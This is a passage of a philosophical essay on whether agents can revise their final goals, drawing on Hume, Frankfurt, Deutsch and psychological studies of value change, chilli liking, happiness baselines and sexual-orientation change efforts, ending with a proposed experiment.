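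Totschnig also argues that a being with a general understanding of the world would see that a goal needs a value to justify it, and would drop a goal that had none. This argument is less convincing. Many addicts pursue a drug they think is worthless, so people can have a goal without believing it is justified. And if a person drops a goal because it doesn't serve some value, then serving that value looks like the real final goal.

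Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory behind the finality argument, though he finds the criticisms far from conclusive. The finality argument applies only to agents with a well-defined final goal to protect. If Yudkowsky is right that evolution left people with no clear top level of goals, the argument doesn't support the claim that humans have fixed super-goals.

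### Where a new final goal could come from

Petersen frames the problem as what he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If you change a final goal for a reason, you must have judged it by some standard, and meeting that standard seems to have been your real final goal. If you change it for no reason, the change is arbitrary and you haven't learned anything.

In *Humean Nature* (2017), Neil Sinhababu defends a modern version of Hume's view, arguing that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing desire combined with a belief. One test case is Roberta, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. She grows up in comfort, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, and joins a boycott to help them. Darwall thought she need not have had any earlier desire that explains her decision. Sinhababu answers that she already wanted people not to suffer,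 and that the film gave her a vivid example.

His answer would only redescribe what happened if the boycott were the only evidence for the earlier desire. But if he is right, Roberta should already have winced at other people's misfortunes, and a dry report of the same facts should have moved her less than the film did. Even so, his principle doesn't require a super-goal. Roberta might have begun with a dozen unconnected desires, any of which could lead to new ones. The principle also allows desires to change without reasoning, as when hunger or habit changes them.

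Petersen tries to escape the dilemma with the example of Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and company over money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and found a better means to it, happiness is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal. Petersen suggests that people judge possible goals by how well they fit with each other and with everything else they believe. Coherence can guide them without being a goal itself, much as a person planning a train journey can avoid contradictions without travelling in order to avoid them.

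In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson had developed a similar idea from Aristotle. He argued that people can make a vague end more specific, even their ultimate end, by looking for the version that fits best with all their other ends. For example, a father who wants to be both honest and kind may decide that honesty doesn't require telling his son every unflattering thought. He has changed what he is aiming at, and neither honesty nor kindness was simply a means to the other.

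But coherence alone doesn't determine which goals a person ends up with. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Scrooge could also have made his goals more coherent by giving up his last traces of sympathy. Whether he does so depends partly on which goals he cares about most, and perhaps those are inborn.

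Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, agrees that we can't justify a final end the way we justify the steps toward it. His solution is that people can want something to live for. He calls this aim a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring another end. A student might choose medicine because she wants a purpose, and later want her patients to recover for their own sake. To check whether their recovery is now a final end for her, we could ask whether she would abandon them if a career in law offered just as strong a sense of purpose. Schmidtz also points out that someone who cares only about survival has a reason to care about something else, because people with something to live for may cope better with danger. That person might then come to love a cause enough to die for it, in which case the goal of survival would have helped produce a goal that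 overrides it.

Harry Frankfurt examined the limits of what people can bring themselves to do. In one of his examples, a mother decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds she can't go through with it. Another example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when told to recant, that he could do no other. Frankfurt thought that Luther had the strength to recant but could not bring himself to want to, and did not wish to be different in this respect. In later work, Frankfurt suggested that nearly everyone is bound in this way to care about staying alive and not being completely alone.

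A person who can't stop caring about something today may later stop caring about it. Luther was once an obedient friar, but after years of study and argument he found it unthinkable to do what the Church asked. His case shows that a person can acquire, partly by thinking, a commitment that he then can't give up at will. It doesn't prove that a final goal changed, because he may have wanted to serve God throughout.

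David Deutsch has the most optimistic view. He holds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he treats objectives as ideas like any others, which people create and improve as they think. For example, a thinking chess player can decide mid-game to look for the most interesting move instead of the winning one. Deutsch also argues that brains, like computers, can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so no idea is permanently out of reach.

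This last argument isn't enough to support Deutsch's view, because people can understand an idea without wanting what it recommends, as when they read a novel about a miser. Deutsch also believes that prehistoric societies trained children so thoroughly that as adults they were psychologically unable to want anything new. If upbringing can do this, we can't assume that genes never do. His view would be hard to defend if free and well-informed people sincerely accepted an argument against one of their goals, tried for years to give up that goal, and still had it.

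### When two goals outweigh a third

The finality argument is strongest against an agent with a single final goal. Suppose instead that a lawyer has three, none of which serves the others. She cares about her standing among other lawyers, about her daughter, and about being honest. Her standing matters most to her, but pursuing it keeps her at the office and tempts her to exaggerate. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how well she would meet each goal.

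| Goal | Importance to her now | Score if she goes on wanting standing | Score if she stops wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Her daughter | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Honesty | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Total, weighted by importance | | 64 | 67 |

By her present values, she would do slightly better to stop wanting standing. Her daughter's gain is worth 16 and the gain in honesty 12, for a total of 28, while the loss of standing counts for 25. Neither gain would outweigh that loss alone, so the result does not depend on a single supreme goal.

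If she were perfectly disciplined, she would just go home earlier and keep the desire, and she would have no reason to change it. She has to change it because she keeps acting on it in the evenings, whatever she decided in the morning. This supports the view that people revise their final goals partly because they are imperfect agents, not the view that they can't revise them.

The woman's weights have changed, so she is not just pursuing the same weighted total more cleverly, as a defender of fixed goals might claim. Suppose that after several years someone offers her a seat on a prestigious committee, which would raise her standing by two points and take one point from her daughter. With her old weights the seat would be worth 10 − 4 = 6, and she would accept. If standing now counts for nothing, the seat is worth −4, and she will refuse, which would show that she now pursues a different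 total.

### Values over the years

People's values are stable but not fixed. Psychologists usually ask the same people to rate a list of values several years apart, then check whether the people who cared most about tradition, for example, are still the ones who care most. Over a few years, the correlations are commonly between 0.5 and 0.8. Measurement error explains part of the gap between these figures and 1. The correlations also can't detect a change that everyone shares, such as a whole generation coming to value security more by the same amount.

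In 2009 Anat Bardi and colleagues reported four studies that followed people over time. Those who had been through more life-changing events tended to change their values more, and when one value became more important, the values that conflict with it usually became less important. We would expect this pattern if people adjust their goals to fit together, as Richardson describes, but it would also appear if a new situation simply made one goal more useful.

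Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues measured the values of 145 people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants valued security and the welfare of all people more, and power and achievement less. But when the researchers measured them again later, some of these changes had partly reversed. Anyone who had measured the migrants only once after the move would have overestimated how much their values had permanently changed.

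We can't tell from these studies whether reflection caused the changes. The psychologist Milton Rokeach came closer to testing that around 1970. He asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values, then showed some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that those earlier students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students who saw this moved equality up their own lists, and the difference was still there more than a year later. Months after the session, the civil rights organisation NAACP invited all the students to join, and those who had seen the comparison were more than twice as likely to respond.

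The letter did not appear to come from the researchers, so a wish to please them doesn't easily explain the responses. The students seem to have noticed a conflict between two of their values and changed one to resolve it. But Rokeach's comment also carried a mild rebuke, and he thought people changed because they were dissatisfied with themselves. Someone who believes self-respect is the hidden super-goal could therefore cite his experiment as support. To test that, researchers could point out the same conflict in a way that lets students keep a good opinion of themselves whichever value they change.

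More recently, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) tried to make students care more about helping people. In three experiments with 142 students in the United States and Israel, some students did exercises that included writing persuasively about why helping matters. They came to rate kindness as more important than a comparison group did. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the change lasted at least four weeks. Four weeks is a short time for judging whether a final goal has changed, and the exercises combined reasons with subtle reminders, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed.

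### Learning to like pain

People can reverse an inborn dislike, as they do with chilli. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, acts on the same nerve endings as painful heat. Babies and almost all animals reject it, yet hundreds of millions of people eat it every day and miss it when they go without it.

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his student Deborah Schiller studied how people come to like chilli in a village in southern Mexico. Nobody forced small children to eat it or rewarded them for it, but they saw older people enjoying it, and most came to like it by about the age of eight. The village's dogs and pigs ate leftovers with chilli sauce for years, but hardly any preferred it. Rozin also tried to make rats like chilli by gradually adding it to their food, and mostly failed.

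People who like chilli are only slightly less sensitive to it than other people, and many enjoy it most when the burn is just short of unbearable, so numbness alone does not explain why they like it. The innate circuit still detects something painful, but they now want the sensation. Rozin calls this benign masochism, because people seem to enjoy a bodily alarm they know is false.

Learning to like chilli changes the value of something the body was built to avoid. A hedonist can reply that chilli lovers have only found a new source of pleasure, and Rozin's work doesn't rule that out. The liking also comes mostly from growing up in a certain place. An adult who decides to learn to like chilli and eats a little more each week revises a taste by self-training, but probably nobody has ever acquired the taste through argument.

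### Does happiness return to a fixed level?

The study usually cited as evidence that everyone has a baseline level of happiness could not show anyone returning to one, because the researchers interviewed each person only once. Some people take the idea of a baseline as a sign that something fundamental in us can't change. In the study, Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were clearly less happy, although popular accounts often say they had recovered completely.

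Studies that follow the same people for years are more informative. In a large German survey, people were on average happier around the time they married, then returned to roughly their earlier level. Widowed people took about eight years to get close to their earlier level. But people who lost their jobs had not fully recovered even after finding new ones, and people who became seriously disabled had a lasting drop in happiness. A Swedish study of lottery players found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

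Even if happiness always returned to the same level, this would not show that people's goals are fixed. The widow may have spent her marriage caring for her husband and the years since campaigning for better hospitals. Her mood could be the same as before while almost everything she wants has changed. A known baseline would be a problem for hedonism, because people who knew about it would have little reason to pursue anything for the sake of lasting happiness.

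### Efforts to change sexual orientation

The best-documented failures of self-revision are attempts to stop being attracted to people of the same sex. Many people who tried believed wholeheartedly that they ought to change and kept trying for years. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies and concluded that such efforts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer claimed in 2003, after interviewing 200 people, that some highly motivated people could change. He withdrew the claim in 2012 because he could not tell whether the interviewees' reports were accurate.

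John Dehlin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,612 current and former Mormons who were attracted to people of the same sex. At least 73 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women had tried to change their orientation, usually by several methods and over many years. They overwhelmingly described the attempts as useless or damaging. The respondents were volunteers recruited online, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part.

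Another American survey, by John Blosnich and colleagues (2020), used a national sample of 1,518 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults. About 7 per cent had been through efforts to change their sexual orientation. They had nearly twice the odds of having thought about suicide as those who had not, even after adjusting for other painful childhood experiences. The two groups might also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, but the pattern fits what many former patients say.

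These cases are strong evidence that sincere belief, effort and years of self-training can leave a desire unchanged. They are not evidence of a super-goal, because sexual orientation differs between people and some people never act on theirs. The failures also don't show that attractions can never change. In Lisa Diamond's ten-year study of 79 women who were not exclusively heterosexual, about two-thirds changed how they described their orientation at least once, though not by trying to.

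Deutsch's supporters could correctly say that the people in Dehlin's survey had no good argument for changing, since there is nothing wrong with same-sex attraction. But those people believed they had one. If only sound arguments can change a desire, his supporters need to explain why an unsound argument would fail to change the desire of someone who accepts it. Many of these people did revise the goal of becoming heterosexual, which they had learned from their families or churches. Some said that trying to change had at least led them to accept themselves.

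### Why people stick to goals they have chosen

People can find it hard to give up even a goal they have only just chosen. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before choosing, and others only afterwards. The second group tended to keep their chosen goal when it turned out to require a lot, although they had not yet put any time or effort into it.

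In another experiment, people worked towards a goal while receiving news about how much it and its alternatives were worth. As they got closer to the goal, they paid less attention to news about the alternatives, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. Someone who has pursued a career for thirty years may therefore seem to have an unchangeable goal when they have only stopped noticing other possibilities.

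Holton and colleagues think this stubbornness is often useful because it saves the effort of constantly reconsidering, protects long-term plans from passing temptations, and keeps people going when the benefit is too distant to feel. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people may start a game of football to see their friends or get exercise, but once it is under way they want to win. They may keep trying to win even after the game stops being good for their health or their friendships. This gives some support to Schmidtz's idea that people can adopt a goal for one reason and then pursue it for its own sake.

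How people choose goals is harder to study, because experimenters usually tell participants what to aim for. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues let 175 people choose their own goals. Each person played an alchemist in an online game and decided 144 times which of six potions to try to make. The only reward for success was seeing the flask fill up.

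The researchers suspected that people choose partly by how close they think they are to a solution, even when they have had no success yet. For a potion made of two of the four ingredients in the right order, there are 12 possible recipes. Someone who has tried three wrong ones still has a fraction

1 − 3/12 = 0.75

of the possibilities left. A model that included this quantity explained people's choices better than one based on visible improvement. People also differed considerably in how they chose.

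People can set themselves goals without any outside reward, as Deutsch says, but their choices depend on fairly regular influences that they may not be aware of. Someone who thinks innate drives lie behind all goals could attribute these choices to curiosity or a liking for mastery. Potions in a game are also very different from anyone's deepest goals, and the players had to choose one whether or not they cared about potions.

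### An experiment on revision

None of these studies has everything needed to show that people revised a goal by reflecting on it. Rokeach gave students a reason to change but did not check what they valued for its own sake. The studies that follow people for years measure lasting change but do not identify its causes. A better experiment could test a goal that people care about but can safely lose, such as being admired by strangers.

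Researchers would recruit 1,200 adults who care a good deal about such admiration and measure how much they would give up for it when it brings them no other benefit. For example, each person could choose between £50 and having their name on a plaque in a town they will never visit. By varying the sum, the researchers could find out how much each person values the plaque. They would also interview the participants and their friends. Anyone who believes in a super-goal would have to name it at this stage.

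The researchers would then assign people at random to four groups of 300:

| Group | What it does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Discusses the best arguments for and against wanting strangers' admiration, and writes down which are convincing | |
| Persuasion | Spends the same time on moving stories that favour giving up the desire but offer no reasons | That any persuasive material would have the same effect |
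| Payment | Receives money for three months to avoid seeking attention | That acting differently for a while is enough |
| Comparison | Discusses an unrelated subject | That people would have changed anyway |

If people's reasons do change their goals, those reasons should predict what they do in situations they have never discussed. If one woman decides that strangers know too little about her for their admiration to mean anything, she should still want the respect of colleagues who know her work well. If another decides that caring about anyone's admiration is foolish, she should lose interest in her colleagues' respect too. To test this, a separate team would read only what each woman wrote and predict her choices in advance.

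Two years later, long after the payments have ended, an organisation with no visible connection to the study would offer everyone a chance of public recognition. If the payment group had only been acting for the money, they should want recognition as much as they did at the start. Suppose that 30 of the 300 people in the comparison group have lost most of their desire for it by then, and 60 of the 300 in the arguments group. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

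√(0.1 × 0.9/300 + 0.2 × 0.8/300) ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9 points. A difference three and a half times as large as its standard error would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The change might still serve a deeper goal. If a defender says that goal is pleasure, the researchers could attach an unpleasant consequence to keeping the new priorities, such as letting a rival take the credit for a participant's work. They would first ask participants how they expected to feel, in the short and the long run, if they kept their new priorities and if they abandoned them. If people abandon the priorities whenever they expect to feel worse for keeping them, the defender's prediction is correct. If many keep them anyway, their other goals do not all serve pleasure.

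The same design would be much harder to use to study the goal of survival, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to argue healthy people out of wanting to live. The evidence will have to come from people who risk or give up their lives for their own reasons.
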